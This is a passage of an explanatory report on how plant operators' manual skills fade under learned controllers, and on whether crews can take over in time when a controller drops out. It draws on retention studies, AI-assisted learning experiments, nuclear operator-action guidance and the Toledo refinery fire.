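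This looks like the plateau in the debutaniser experiment, but the meta-analysis can't confirm it. Each row combines different tasks and people, so the smaller loss at one to three months doesn't mean anyone's skill recovered. The studies with long gaps may have used easier tasks or trained people better. About 88% of the results came from laboratories, and the tasks ranged from mazes and gymnastic balancing to instrument flying.

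A few studies compared gaps of different lengths for the same task. Gawron describes a 1973 simulator study of 15 naval aviators who made three carrier landings each. Those who hadn't flown for a year did slightly worse than current pilots, but those who hadn't flown for two years did no worse than the one-year group. With so few pilots, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

Other experiments in Gawron's review found different patterns. In the simulated space missions, skill loss increased linearly over gaps of 30, 90 and 120 days. In a 1962 study of a complex tracking task, people kept nearly all their skill through the 14th month, then got worse. There is evidently no standard rate of skill fade that a plant could apply to its operators.

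More training usually slows the loss. An earlier review that Gawron quotes found that the main predictor of how much skill people kept was the level they had reached by the end of training. This advantage may not last, however. In a 1958 tracking experiment, people who had practised for eight hours were no better after two years than people who had practised for one hour.

### Eight months away from a simulated cabin

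Most of these tasks have little in common with running a distillation column, but Sauer, Hockey and Wastell (2000) used a closer one in *Effects of training on short- and long-term skill retention*. Participants looked after a simulated spacecraft cabin in which automatic controllers kept the oxygen, carbon dioxide, pressure, temperature and humidity within range. These five variables affected one another, as the variables in a distillation column do. When a component failed, the participant had to control the affected variables manually, find the fault and order a repair that took a minute.

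Twenty-five people from a university, mostly engineers and scientists, trained for about six hours. Thirteen learned to follow set procedures for each fault, while the other twelve learned how the system worked and practised predicting the effects of faults. Eight months later, 17 of the 25 took a second test after a three-minute warm-up. They had a fault-finding guide for both tests.

| Measure | First test | Eight months later |
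|---|---|---|
| Time out of range, overall | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| Time out of range, faults practised in training | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Time out of range, new faults of a familiar kind | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| Time out of range, failures that also disabled a control panel | 12.8% | 6.2% |
| Faults diagnosed wrongly at the first attempt | 13.1% | 18.2% |
| Average time to identify a fault | 101 s | 122 s |

Overall control improved after eight months without practice, which the researchers had not expected. The improvement came mainly from the control-panel failures, which participants could neither repair nor handle in the usual way. Control got worse for the practised faults, where time out of range doubled, though from a very low level. The rise in wrong diagnoses was too small to distinguish from chance.

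Participants may have lost skill during the long break and still scored better at the retest than in the first hour of the first test. That test lasted three hours, and the researchers compared only its first hour with the retest. Participants had another two hours of practice before the break, and probably met more control-panel failures in that time. Their skill when the break began may therefore have been well above the level in the first column of the table.

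Extra effort may also have masked some loss of skill. Sauer and colleagues expected people under strain to keep up their performance on the most important task and do worse on others. Participants also had to record a tank level every three minutes, and the share of readings they missed rose from 10.9% to 14.9%, though that change, too, could have been chance.

People who had learned procedures slowed down more between the two tests than people who had learned how the system worked. Their time to identify a fault rose from 92 to 131 seconds, compared with a rise from 109 to 113 seconds in the other group. Only ten people from one group and seven from the other came back for the second test, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But the result fits the idea that someone who understands a system can work out a forgotten step, while someone who memorised the steps has to look it up.

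The cabin experiment found little overall loss after eight months, while the debutaniser experiment found a halving after two weeks, but they tested people differently. Sauer's participants could consult a guide and warm up, and in most conditions the automatic controllers kept most of the variables in range. Henry's students may have had no such help. A takeover in a plant falls somewhere between the two, because the operator has procedures and a working base layer but no scheduled warm-up before the learned controller drops out.

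### Which parts last and which go

Studies that measured several skills in the same people suggest that they retain manual control longer than memorised procedures. Gawron cites a 1972 study by Sitterley and Berge in which people controlled a simulated space vehicle from launch to orbit. Without practice, their continuous control declined only moderately in the first three months, but they performed procedures much worse after one month, and this performance fell sharply again by the fourth. A 1960 experiment on instrument flying also found that skill in procedures declined more than tracking, particularly for emergency procedures.

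The meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues, however, found more skill loss on tasks without a fixed sequence (average *d* of −1.04) than on tasks with one, such as preflight checks (−0.71). They had predicted the opposite. But the tasks without a fixed sequence included both tracking and problem solving, which may fade at very different rates. When they divided the same results into physical and cognitive tasks, the average *d* was −0.75 for physical tasks and −1.15 for cognitive ones. Hand control could therefore last well while problem solving fades faster than either hand control or procedures.

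People can also retain procedures if they learn them thoroughly. In 1978, Johnson taught people to set up a simulated conveyor painting process with 83 steps and 24 numerical settings. Gawron reports no significant loss after 70 days. This is one of the few tasks in the review that resembles industrial work, and people retained it better than most of the military and aviation procedures.

A board operator's "manual" skill is mostly cognitive. Typing 330 K into a setpoint box takes no dexterity, and the hard part is the judgement behind it. People can drive a car after years without practice, but operators may not keep the feel of a column as well. Steering relies on trained movements and gives feedback within a fraction of a second, whereas the column responds half an hour later, when other things have changed too.

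Airline pilots also retain some manual-flying skills better than others. Flight Safety Foundation describes a study led by Stephen Casner of NASA's Ames Research Center. Sixteen airline pilots flew routine and non-routine scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator while the researchers varied the level of automation and graded their performance. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control remained strong, even among those who said they seldom practised these skills. Other skills needed for manual flight, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, had not lasted as well.

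Column control is more like keeping track of position than moving the control yoke, because the pilot has to maintain a mental picture and project it forward. The finding that pilots kept their manual skills is therefore less reassuring for board operators than it first appears. The study also tested only 16 people. Airline pilots normally fly at least the take-off by hand, while an operator whose learned controller has wide closed-loop authority may go months without choosing a setpoint.

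Speed and accuracy can also fade separately. In the meta-analysis, the average *d* was −0.32 for tasks scored by speed and −1.00 for tasks scored by accuracy. An operator might therefore respond to an alarm as quickly as before but make worse moves, and a plant that measured only response time would miss the problem. However, the two averages come from different studies, and Sauer's procedure-trained participants became slower without a significant rise in wrong diagnoses.

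How much skill is lost may also depend on the conditions in which it is used. The average *d* was −0.94 when the later test took place in much the same conditions as the training, and −2.07 when the conditions differed, although the second figure is based on only four results. Operators who learned to run a column during calm, planned periods may find it much harder to use what they know during an upset, with alarms sounding and field operators on the radio.

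### How long operators go without practice

The time between an operator's manual periods depends on the controller's reliability and the shift pattern. If a controller fails once every 2,000 running hours, each of four operators takes over about once every eleven months. Planned outages would shorten this interval, but a controller in service 99% of the time leaves only 88 hours of manual operation a year, or 22 hours per operator if shared equally. If those hours fall within one or two long outages, some operators may get none.

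With gaps this long, the speed of the decline hardly matters. Suppose *τ* is three months for an experienced operator, more than ten times as long as on the faster curve for Henry's students. After eleven months, the operator would retain only about 2.5% of the skill they were going to lose. They would take over at close to *P∞* whether the decline took two weeks or six months.

How quickly skill fades matters in the first months after a plant widens a controller's authority. If the controller drops out in the third week, operators with a *τ* of three months will have lost only about a fifth of what they will eventually lose, and the takeover may go well. A manager could easily take this success as proof that the crew has kept its skill. The same crew might do much worse a year later with the same controller and the same fault.

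The level of the plateau is therefore more useful to know for a plant that relies on its operators as a fallback. It cannot be inferred from the student experiments. It probably depends a great deal on how long each operator ran the unit manually before the controller took over, and on whether the operator learned why the column responds as it does or only which values to enter.

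## Operators who never learned to run the unit by hand

The plateau *P∞* applies to operators who could once run the unit well by hand. An operator who joins after a learned controller has taken over may never have acquired that skill.

Suppose two operators overshoot badly when they try to raise the acetone's purity with the controller off. The first ran the column manually for ten years but has had little practice in the last three. The second joined two years ago and never learned to run it by hand. The first has seen the results of hundreds of moves and mostly needs reminding how slowly the column responds, so a short refresher should restore much of the skill. The second needs initial training, which means making moves on the real column or a simulator, waiting for the results and learning from the mistakes.

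One test score can't distinguish operators who have lost their manual skill from those who never learned it. A second test after a few hours of practice might, because those who once had the skill should improve much faster. The distinction also affects how to read the research. In the debutaniser experiment, the students trained for three weeks before they relied on APC, so their results concern the loss of a learned skill. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) likewise separates evidence about how people form a skill from estimates of how it deteriorates over the long term.

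### Skills that the first crew brought with it

In 1983, former manual operators were monitoring many of the newly automated plants. Bainbridge reported a concern that these plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators would not have. If a company automates a unit and keeps its crew, several takeovers may go well because of skills the crew learned before automation. The company could mistake this for evidence that operators need little manual training.

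Classroom teaching can't easily replace that experience. Bainbridge argued that knowledge of a process develops only when people use it and see whether it worked. Without practical exercises, trainees understand little of what they hear because they have nothing to relate it to, and remember little because they have never had to recall it on the job. A trainee can learn from a slide that a change to the top-tray setpoint takes over an hour to have its full effect, but it is harder to leave the setpoint alone for that hour while the purity is still off target.

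John Rezabek's column in Control Global describes the same generational change under MPC. The first operators had helped the control engineers build the models, and the younger operators who succeeded them had never known the unit without MPC. This is one practitioner's recollection, but it suggests that a first crew may have a second advantage. Operators who help with the test moves see how the unit responds to each one, so they know something about both the process and the controller's model of it.

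### Twenty operators over ten years

Suppose 20 operators have all run their units manually when the plant gives its learned controllers wide authority. Two operators leave each year, starting with the most experienced, and their replacements learn the job with the controllers on. After five years, 10 of the 20 operators have manual experience, and after ten years none do.

Younger operators also change jobs, so the decline would probably be slower. If two random operators leave each year, the expected number with manual experience after *t* years is 20 × 0.9^*t*. The last column below uses the first assumption to give the chance that two operators picked at random for a shift both lack manual experience.

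| Years since the change | Experienced operators, if they leave first | Experienced operators, if departures are random | Chance that a pair has no manual experience, if the experienced leave first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 0% |
| 2 | 16 | 16 | 3% |
| 5 | 10 | 12 | 24% |
| 8 | 4 | 9 | 63% |
| 10 | 0 | 7 | 100% |

A manager could delay the problem by rostering operators in pairs, with at least one experienced operator in each. At five years, the ten experienced operators who remain are just enough for ten pairs, but after that some pairs must go without. Their own skill could also have faded over those five years, so the count may overstate how much they could help.

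This weakens the backup plan of calling someone more experienced when the automation fails. Bainbridge pointed out that the supervisor cannot take over either without having kept up the relevant knowledge and practice. In the tenth year of this example, the crew may have no one who has done so.

### What a trainee sees at the console

New board operators have traditionally learned much of the job from colleagues. Dzyacky (2014), in *The Capability-Demand Gap in US Refining and Petrochemical Console Operations*, writes that at many American sites a trainee "shadows" a qualified operator for weeks or months, until the trainee can repeat that person's main tasks. No regulator set a minimum curriculum or checked competence. Dzyacky was director of training services at a training company, so he had an interest in finding this inadequate, but he had also worked as an operator and trained operators.

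Shadowing lets a trainee see work at its true pace, see the signals that operators must respond to and get a proper feel for the controls (Shepherd, 1992). These advantages all depend on someone working the controls while the trainee is there. When a learned controller runs the unit, the trainee mostly watches a colleague supervise. The trainee can still learn what alarms mean, where to find procedures and whom to call, but sees few examples of a person choosing a setpoint.

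Dzyacky observes that operators who become trainers teach what they know. In the first years after the change, trainers can at least describe how the column behaved under manual control, but later trainers who learned with the controller on have no such memories to pass on. Dzyacky also quotes a warning from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, part of AIChE, that informal training can pass bad practices from one generation to the next. A habit such as leaving a setpoint clamped could spread this way among operators who have never seen what the clamp prevents.

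Operators who never learned to run the unit by hand won't learn quickly through ordinary work. If the controller is in service 99% of the time, each operator might get only 22 hours of manual practice a year, less than the 24 hours an operator on a manually run column gets in two 12-hour shifts.

### The case for relying on the controller

Companies adopt learned controllers partly because their experienced operators are leaving, as ENEOS and Honeywell have indicated. Honeywell's claim that newcomers could run plants with a veteran's knowledge depends on software agents taking over the mental work of handling abnormal situations.

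This argument is stronger than it may look, because plants often cannot keep their experienced operators. If a refinery rejects the controller, those operators still retire, and the newcomers who replace them make beginners' mistakes while running the column by hand. Rezabek writes that people typically need years to learn a process and that companies struggle to find recruits who will stay that long. A controller that performs well from a recruit's first day would prevent many beginners' mistakes.

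In an interview with Chemical Processing, Strobhar says that advanced process control always acts like an experienced operator, whatever the skill of the person at the console, and calls it a potential cure for the loss of skills through retirement. But he expects new operators who have relied on it to perform below the level companies want when someone turns it off or it drops out.

Honeywell's claim and Strobhar's warning can both be true, because they apply to different conditions. These invented performance scores, out of 100, show how:

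| Operator | Controller on | Controller off |
|---|---|---|
| Has run the unit manually for years | 95 | 80 |
| Has always had the controller | 95 | 40 |

The newcomer matches the veteran when the controller is on, as Honeywell promises, but scores 40 points lower when it is off. If the controller is on for 99% of the year, the newcomer averages 94.45 and the veteran 94.85, so a manager comparing their results for the year would see almost no difference. The average also weights every hour equally, although the hours with the controller off are more likely to include upsets.

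Some plants may be able to do without manual operation. Strobhar says that certain batch operations, which make products in separate lots, have become so complex that companies accept they can't run them manually when the automation fails. He doubts that large continuous plants can simply shut down when that happens.

Other plants have to decide how much to spend on a skill they seldom use. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity* describes an economic model in which a firm keeps its workers engaged, even though this lowers current output, because engagement builds the skill they need when the AI fails. The model treats an AI system's capability and reliability as separate quantities. A learned controller could likewise outperform every veteran operator while running and still drop out several times a year. Improving its steam savings would not reduce the need for operators who can take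 over.

### Experiments on learning with AI help

Research on people who learn with AI assistants also finds a difference between how well they perform with help and what they can do without it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant, with 26 in each group. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two coding tasks, and the assistant could write complete solutions to both. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

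The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on average, a standardised difference of 0.738. That is about 15% of the available points, although the paper calls it 17%, and a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, gives the averages as 50% and 67%. The two groups took about the same time. Everyone with AI finished the second task, while four people without it did not, so the AI group would have looked slightly better if judged only by completed work.

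The gap was largest on debugging questions, which asked people to find and explain errors. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them without help, which Shen and Tamkin think is why they learned more. Operators also learn from errors. For example, an operator might overshoot a purity target and discover that the last move was still taking effect, but loses that chance to learn if a controller prevents the overshoot.

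The AI group scored lower at every level of coding experience, and more than half of the participants had at least seven years of it. This suggests that an operator with years of experience on one unit may still have trouble learning how another responds if it is already under a learned controller when they transfer.

How people used the assistant may matter a great deal. Seven participants who asked only conceptual questions and fixed their own errors averaged 65% on the quiz, while four who let the assistant write all the code averaged 39%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the better learners may have preferred to ask questions.

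*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews larger experiments with mixed results. In a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students, access to an ordinary AI tutor raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered scores by 17% on a later exam taken without AI. When the tutor gave hints rather than solutions, practice scores rose by 127% and the researchers detected no loss on the exam. In trials with a total of 1,222 people, Liu and colleagues also found worse performance after the help ended, by about 0.42 standard deviations on average. The difference was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions.

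AI help doesn't always prevent learning. In an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, access to an assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain was still there a week later. The people who benefited had mainly used the assistant to explain concepts.

In all these experiments, people worked at a task and could ask for help. A trainee supervising a learned controller in closed loop may have no part in choosing the moves, and a trained policy usually can't answer questions about them. Such a trainee is probably most like the programmers who delegated all their coding, which is a reason to expect poor learning. But trainees in a plant have months to learn and colleagues to ask, while Shen and Tamkin's participants had little more than half an hour. The effect sizes from these experiments can't be transferred to a control room.

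In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't asked. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask, so the help didn't necessarily cause the difference. But performance with AI consistently overestimated how well people would do alone. A plant that qualifies new operators while the controller is running would therefore risk overestimating how well they can run the unit by hand.

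### Trainees on simulated plants

Experiments with simulated processes are closer to control-room work. In one, trainees ran a simulated pasteuriser. Some worked manually, some could switch automation on themselves, and some had automation that switched on by itself. Automation helped at first but hindered performance later in training. Trainees whose automation had switched on by itself did worse once it was removed. Automation also weakened the link between trainees' intelligence and their performance, so performance during training may have been a poorer guide to who would cope without automation.

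A controller can also be used to train operators well, at least for one trainee. In *Shadow operator*, Yang, Shao and colleagues (2023) worked with a Chinese plant that separates air into oxygen, nitrogen and argon. Its operators have to change the oxygen output to suit a steelworks, and a 5% change typically takes 80 to 100 actions within 20 minutes. The researchers used a form of model predictive control (MPC) to train one novice, while the plant's chief operator, who had averaged 97.6 out of 100 in a skills competition, trained another of similar initial ability.

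Two trainees, one taught by the controller and the other by the chief operator, each took 27 tests in which they changed the output manually without help. The controller's trainee scored lower than the chief operator's in the first eight tests and higher from the ninth, averaging 91.7 points over the last six compared with 85.3. The controller's trainee was also quicker to take over when the researchers made the controller choose bad moves. Because only one person was taught each way, differences between the two trainees could explain all of these results.

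Both trainees had to make the moves themselves in every test, so neither learned by supervision alone. In one stage of training, the controller started with all ten adjustable variables and handed them over until the trainee ran the whole task. A staged rollout does the reverse, with the controller taking over more of the setpoints while a recruit is still learning what they do.

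## Taking over when the controller is shed

When a learned controller drops out, the operator on duty has to run the unit by hand, even if they have never done so. They have to get it under control before the process reaches a limit, and the process keeps changing while they work out what has happened.

Suppose the example column's bottom product flows into a vessel, and the learned controller sets the outflow. The controller is shed when the vessel is 50% full. The outflow stays at its last setpoint, but more liquid now arrives than leaves, so the level rises by 2 percentage points a minute. At 90%, the safety system trips the unit. The times in this example are illustrative, not measured.

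### From the shed to a stable plant

The operator has to notice the shed before responding to it. Noticing takes no time if the operator switched the controller off on purpose. After an automatic shed it may take several minutes, because a frozen setpoint causes no sudden change. In the example, the vessel is at 54% two minutes after the shed, which looks normal. The control system can display a message, but an upset produces many other messages at the same time. The example allows 4 minutes for the operator to notice the shed.

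Next, the operator has to learn the plant's state, for which the example allows 10 minutes. For the vessel, that means finding out that the level is rising, how fast, and whether the cause is more inflow or less outflow. The operator also needs to know which loops are still in automatic, where the controller left its setpoints and which readings to trust. An operator who has kept their process feel may know most of this already, but one who hasn't looked at the unit for an hour has to reconstruct it from the trends.

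The plant may also be harder to control by the time the operator takes over. If the controller has spent weeks compensating for a fouled heat exchanger, the cooling valve may already be almost fully open, leaving the operator little room to open it further.

The operator then decides whether to hold, move or shut down. Holding means leaving the setpoints alone and letting the base layer work, which is sensible when only the software has failed and the plant is steady. It is wrong for the vessel, where the level would keep rising. Moving means changing a setpoint or a valve, such as increasing the outflow, and the operator needs a good idea of how much to change it. Shutting down spares the operator from controlling a process they don't understand, but it loses production and the restart is risky. Operators may put off the choice to gather more information, but in practice this is the same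 as holding, and the level rises 2 points a minute while they wait. In the example, the operator has 3 minutes to decide.

Entering a new setpoint takes seconds, but a field operator may have to walk to a stuck valve. The plant then needs time to respond. An operator who makes another move too soon may start the kind of oscillation that unpractised operators cause. Acting and waiting together take 5 minutes.

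The sum of these times is only a rough estimate. A good operator may start deciding while still reading the trends, which saves time. But if the level doesn't respond as expected, the operator has to go back and work out why.

### Time available and time required

A takeover succeeds only if the time available is greater than the time required. If the process moves at a steady rate:

*time available = (limit − present value) / rate of change*

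For the vessel, this is (90 − 50)/2, or 20 minutes. The time required is 4 + 10 + 3 + 5, or 22 minutes. The operator makes the right move after about 17 minutes, with the vessel at 84%, but the unit trips before the move has taken full effect.

The same test gives very different results for slower and faster equipment. In the table, the column's purity starts 1.5 percentage points above the minimum that customers accept and falls by half a point an hour. The centrifugal compressor needs a minimum flow, below which gas can surge backwards and damage it. Its flow starts 10 points above that minimum and falls by half a point a second. These figures are also illustrative.

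| | Vessel | Slow column | Fast compressor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 20 min | 180 min | 20 s |
| Noticing | 4 min | 15 min | 5 s |
| Learning the plant's state | 10 min | 20 min | 30 s |
| Deciding | 3 min | 10 min | 10 s |
| Acting and waiting for the response | 5 min | 70 min | 10 s |
| Time required | 22 min | 115 min | 55 s |
| Margin | −2 min | +65 min | −35 s |

If the operator's first move on the column is right, there is more than an hour to spare. Most of the time required is waiting for the column to respond, so if that move is wrong, a second one needs another 70 minutes, which brings the total to 185 minutes and uses up the margin. Operators of slow equipment therefore have little time to learn by trial and error, even when they have plenty of time to think.

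Training can't make an operator fast enough to save the compressor. Even one who noticed instantly that the controller had been shed, and already knew the machine's state, would need all of the 20 seconds available to decide, act and see the result. A plant has to rely on automatic protection that keeps working when the learned controller drops out.

Small changes matter most for the vessel. If the plant normally kept it at 40% instead of 50%, the operator would have 25 minutes, 3 more than the takeover requires. If the operator noticed within a minute that the controller had been shed, the time required would fall to 19 minutes and the takeover would just succeed from 50%.

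### How nuclear plants demonstrate a margin

Nuclear regulators have had to decide how much evidence a margin like this needs. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2007 guide, *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852), helps the agency's staff judge whether a plant can rely on people to operate equipment by hand after a fire. It covers work outside the main control room, such as reopening a valve that closed because of the fire. Its definitions apply well to process plants, but any times measured for such work in nuclear plants would not.

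The guide measures available time from the cue for an action to the harm that would follow if nobody acted. On the vessel, the cue might be a message that the controller has dropped out or, if the control system shows no such message, a high-level alarm at 75%. That alarm would sound 12.5 minutes after the shed, leaving 7.5 minutes before the trip, but the steps after noticing take 18 minutes. *Post-Fire Safe Shutdown Operator Manual Actions*, one nuclear plant's evaluation under the guide, covers the timing of cues, including estimates of how long smoke detectors take to respond.

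The guide also distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. An action is feasible if people can complete it within the available time, and reliable if different crews can do so repeatedly, with a high success rate, under somewhat varying conditions. According to the guide, one success in three attempts shows that an action is feasible but not necessarily that it is reliable.

The vessel shows how far apart the two can be. Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* describes a calculation that uses the median response time, which half of all crews will exceed. Assume that noticing, learning the plant's state and deciding take a median of 17 minutes, and that about two-thirds of crews take between 11 and 25 minutes. With a lognormal curve, a common choice for response times because it allows for a few very slow ones, and a fixed 5 minutes for acting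 and waiting, the shares of crews that finish in time are:

| Time available | Crews that finish in time |
|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 38% |
| 22 minutes | 50% |
| 30 minutes | 83% |
| 38 minutes | 95% |

A typical crew needs 22 minutes to take over, but 19 crews in 20 would succeed only if the plant gave them at least 38 minutes. With only 20 minutes available, a single trial would succeed more than a third of the time, and a manager who saw a successful trial might conclude that crews can take over in time.

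NUREG-1852 calls for timed demonstrations in which people carry out the actions as far as possible. It also covers whether they have suitable procedures, training, communications and staffing. To decide how much time margin to add, a panel of experts met twice in 2004 and estimated how much longer various influences could make each step. Process plants could time takeovers from a learned controller in much the same way.

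The guide also distinguishes reactive actions, which require a diagnosis, from preventive actions, which people take as soon as they enter the fire procedure, without further diagnosis. A plant could gain time by choosing a preventive action in advance for when the controller is shed, such as cutting the feed to the column.

Suppose the operator notices after 4 minutes that the controller has been shed, spends 1 minute cutting the feed, and the cut halves the rate at which the level rises after another 2 minutes. The vessel is then at 64% and rising by 1 point a minute, so it would trip 33 minutes after the controller was shed. The remaining steps take 18 minutes and finish at minute 23, leaving a 10-minute margin instead of a 2-minute shortfall. But engineers would have to check beforehand that cutting the feed is safe in any state in which the controller might drop out, because on some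 units it could starve equipment downstream.

### Why sheds and upsets coincide

The same event can disable the controller and disturb the plant, so operators may have to take over during an upset. Their job would be easier if controllers were shed at random, because most sheds would then happen while the plant was calm.

A failed sensor is the simplest example. If the top-tray thermometer on the column fails, the learned controller may drop out and the temperature loop below it may switch to manual, as the fired heater's loop did. The operator then has to control the top of the column without its main measurement.

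A large disturbance can have the same effect. An unusual feed may push the column into conditions outside the controller's training data, where engineers may have configured it to disengage. A power dip can stop a pump and the controller's computer together. Operators also tend to switch a controller off when its moves stop making sense to them, which is more likely when the plant is behaving strangely.

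Suppose upsets take up 100 of every 10,000 running hours. If the controller drops out about once every 5,000 hours in normal operation and once every 33 hours during upsets, it will drop out about twice in normal operation and three times during upsets. Those five sheds still average one per 2,000 hours, the rate assumed in earlier examples, but 60% of them happen in the 1% of hours when the operator is already busy.

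An upset shortens the time available and lengthens the time required. If the disturbance doubles the rise in the vessel's level to 4 points a minute, the time available falls from 20 minutes to 10. If a sensor has also failed, and learning the plant's state takes 15 minutes instead of 10, the time required rises from 22 minutes to 27. A planned handover while the plant is steady therefore shows very little about whether an operator could take over during an upset.

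### Upsets in a simulated formaldehyde plant

The experiments closest to such a takeover used a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes the full design. The 92 volunteers were mostly master's students in chemical engineering at the Politecnico di Torino in Italy. After a short video and 30 to 45 minutes of training, each person handled three faults in separate tests of 15 to 18 minutes. The plant had 80 alarms, some of them irrelevant. The researchers divided the volunteers into four groups with different support.

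| Group | Procedures | Colours show alarm priority | AI recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On paper | No | No |
| 2 | On paper | Yes | No |
| 3 | On screen | Yes | No |
| 4 | On screen | Yes | Yes |

In one test, the automatic pressure control on the methanol tank failed. Nitrogen stopped flowing into the tank while a pump kept drawing methanol out, so the pressure fell. The participant had to switch the nitrogen valve to manual and set the flow. This resembles a controller being shed during an upset, because one failure both removed automatic control and disturbed the plant. However, the failure was in the base control layer, and no learned controller had been running the tank.

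In another test, the main nitrogen supply failed. Participants had to switch to a backup, which took two minutes to start, and slow the pump in the meantime. The hardest test began with a failed temperature control that nobody could fix from the control room. Participants had to call a supervisor, who sent a field operator, and keep the reactor from overheating while other alarms sounded.

The AI recommendations in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) came from two models. A probabilistic model identified the fault and a suitable range for the response, and a reinforcement-learning agent then picked a value. For the failed pressure control, the probabilistic model recommended a nitrogen flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour, and the agent recommended 5.6. The system ignored the agent's value if it fell outside the range. The participant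 still had to make the adjustment.

Mietkiewicz and colleagues compared 25 people who had AI recommendations with 23 who had only the on-screen procedures. Those with AI switched to manual and made the correct adjustment sooner in the two nitrogen tests, but the groups did not differ significantly in the temperature test. Overall workload ratings did not differ significantly, although people with AI reported less frustration. The questionnaire results therefore don't fully support the paper's claim that AI reduced cognitive workload.

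People with AI also seemed to understand the situation less well. They scored lower when researchers questioned them during the tests, though not when they rated their own awareness afterwards. This could be because they followed advice without working out the fault. Some of the difference in scores may also come from the questions, since those that Amazu and colleagues list were not the same for everyone. People without AI had to say why an alarm had gone off and what they intended to do, while people with AI had to say what the suggestion was about and whether it was clear.

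Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, looked more closely at the period when alarms piled up. Participants with AI became less accurate and rated their workload higher. Across all the tests, they were faster than the other group, but the consequences for the plant, such as a shutdown or an overheated reactor, were nearly the same. Perhaps most participants in both groups either had time to spare or were in too much trouble for a little extra time to help.

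Abbas and colleagues suggest either letting the system act by itself or having people handle the problem manually when a situation is too complex for people to follow the recommendations precisely. These remedies are opposites, and the experiment tested neither.

*Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes errors at every step of a takeover. Several participants did not immediately notice the AI's suggestion. Others misidentified an alarm and opened the wrong procedure. One person clicked the emergency shutdown button while trying to close a window, because both buttons were blue. Some procedures didn't specify how long to wait after a move, and participants were tempted to react straight away.

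During the temperature test, the supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm and ignore the rest, but they all kept turning to other alarms. Plant managers therefore can't assume that operators will stick to a sensible priority when the screen is busy, even if they are clearly told to.

Some participants used the AI only when short of time, and stopped using it when its advice seemed to conflict with the written procedure. An operator who has just lost a learned controller may likewise doubt any other software meant to help.

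The participants were novices with about an hour of training, and they knew that something was about to go wrong. Experienced operators would probably do better. But the participants hadn't spent months supervising a controller, during which they could have lost practice or stopped paying attention. The experiments are good evidence of how alarms and advice affect people during an upset, but they don't measure a takeover from a learned controller.

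### Alarm floods and the Toledo refinery fire

Alarms should help operators notice a problem sooner, but a large upset may set off more alarms than they can use. This happened at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, where a fire killed two employees on 20 September 2022. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) lists four safety issues: preventing liquid overflows, managing abnormal situations, alarm floods and learning from incidents. None of these concerns a learned controller, but the accident is relevant here to alarm load and decisions under pressure.

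The upset began almost a day before the fire. According to The Chemical Engineer's *CSB releases final report on fatal bp-Husky Toledo refinery explosion*, water built up in a drum on one of the crude oil units and liquid overflowed into other equipment. Staff then had to move naphtha, a flammable liquid, to other storage. At about 6:09 p.m. on the day of the fire, naphtha began to fill a fuel gas mixing drum that normally contains only vapour. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Refinery* (2023) describes how it overflowed into pipes leading to the refinery's boilers and furnaces, and some of those boilers and furnaces began to pour out smoke.

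Two employees released the drum's contents to the ground, where they formed a vapour cloud. Draining began at about 6:32 and the cloud ignited at about 6:46, according to the Board's times reported in *BP's Toledo refinery hit by multiple problems, leak before fire, agency finds* (Shivaprasad, Patel and Verma, 2023). The fire started only 37 minutes after naphtha first entered the drum. Insurance Journal (2024) puts the damage at about $597 million, including the loss of use of the refinery.

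The U.S. Chemical Safety Board defines an alarm flood as more alarms than board operators can effectively manage or respond to. It counted 3,712 alarms in the nearly 12 hours before the fire, an average of more than five a minute, and found that they contributed to delays and errors in responding to the overflow. If each alarm had needed 30 seconds of attention, the total would have been about 31 hours of work. Several operators shared this work while also running the refinery.

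An alarm flood lengthens a takeover because operators can't think about the plant while they are checking alarms. If *n* alarms arrive each minute and each takes *k* minutes to check, the thinking steps take 1/(1 − *nk*) times as long. At Toledo's average rate, with one operator spending 5 seconds on each alarm, the alarms would occupy 43% of the operator's time. The 17 minutes of noticing, learning the plant's state and deciding on the vessel would become about 30. The whole takeover would then take 35 minutes, but only 20 would be available. At 12 seconds per alarm, checking alarms would take up all of the operator's time.

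Operators can save time by silencing alarms without reading them, but they may then miss a critical one. In the formaldehyde experiment, the group without colour-coded priorities had to find the critical alarm by trial and error. Amazu and colleagues report that this group took longer to react and respond than the others.

Even with fewer alarms, the Toledo crew would have lacked guidance on what to do. AIHA (2024), drawing on the Board's findings, reports that the refinery relied on operators to respond to upsets but had not considered what could happen if the drum filled with liquid, and gave them no procedure for that case. Draining the drum removed liquid that should not have been there but created a more dangerous problem outside. Because the refinery hadn't specified the right response, nobody could have shown that it was feasible, let alone reliable, in the terms of NUREG-1852.

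BP had also investigated a related incident in the same area of the refinery in 2019, according to Chemistry World, but did not develop new safety measures to prevent a recurrence. Staff at a plant with a learned controller could make the same mistake after a takeover nearly fails, particularly if the safety system trips the unit in time and everyone treats the trip as a success.

### Failures after a learned controller drops out

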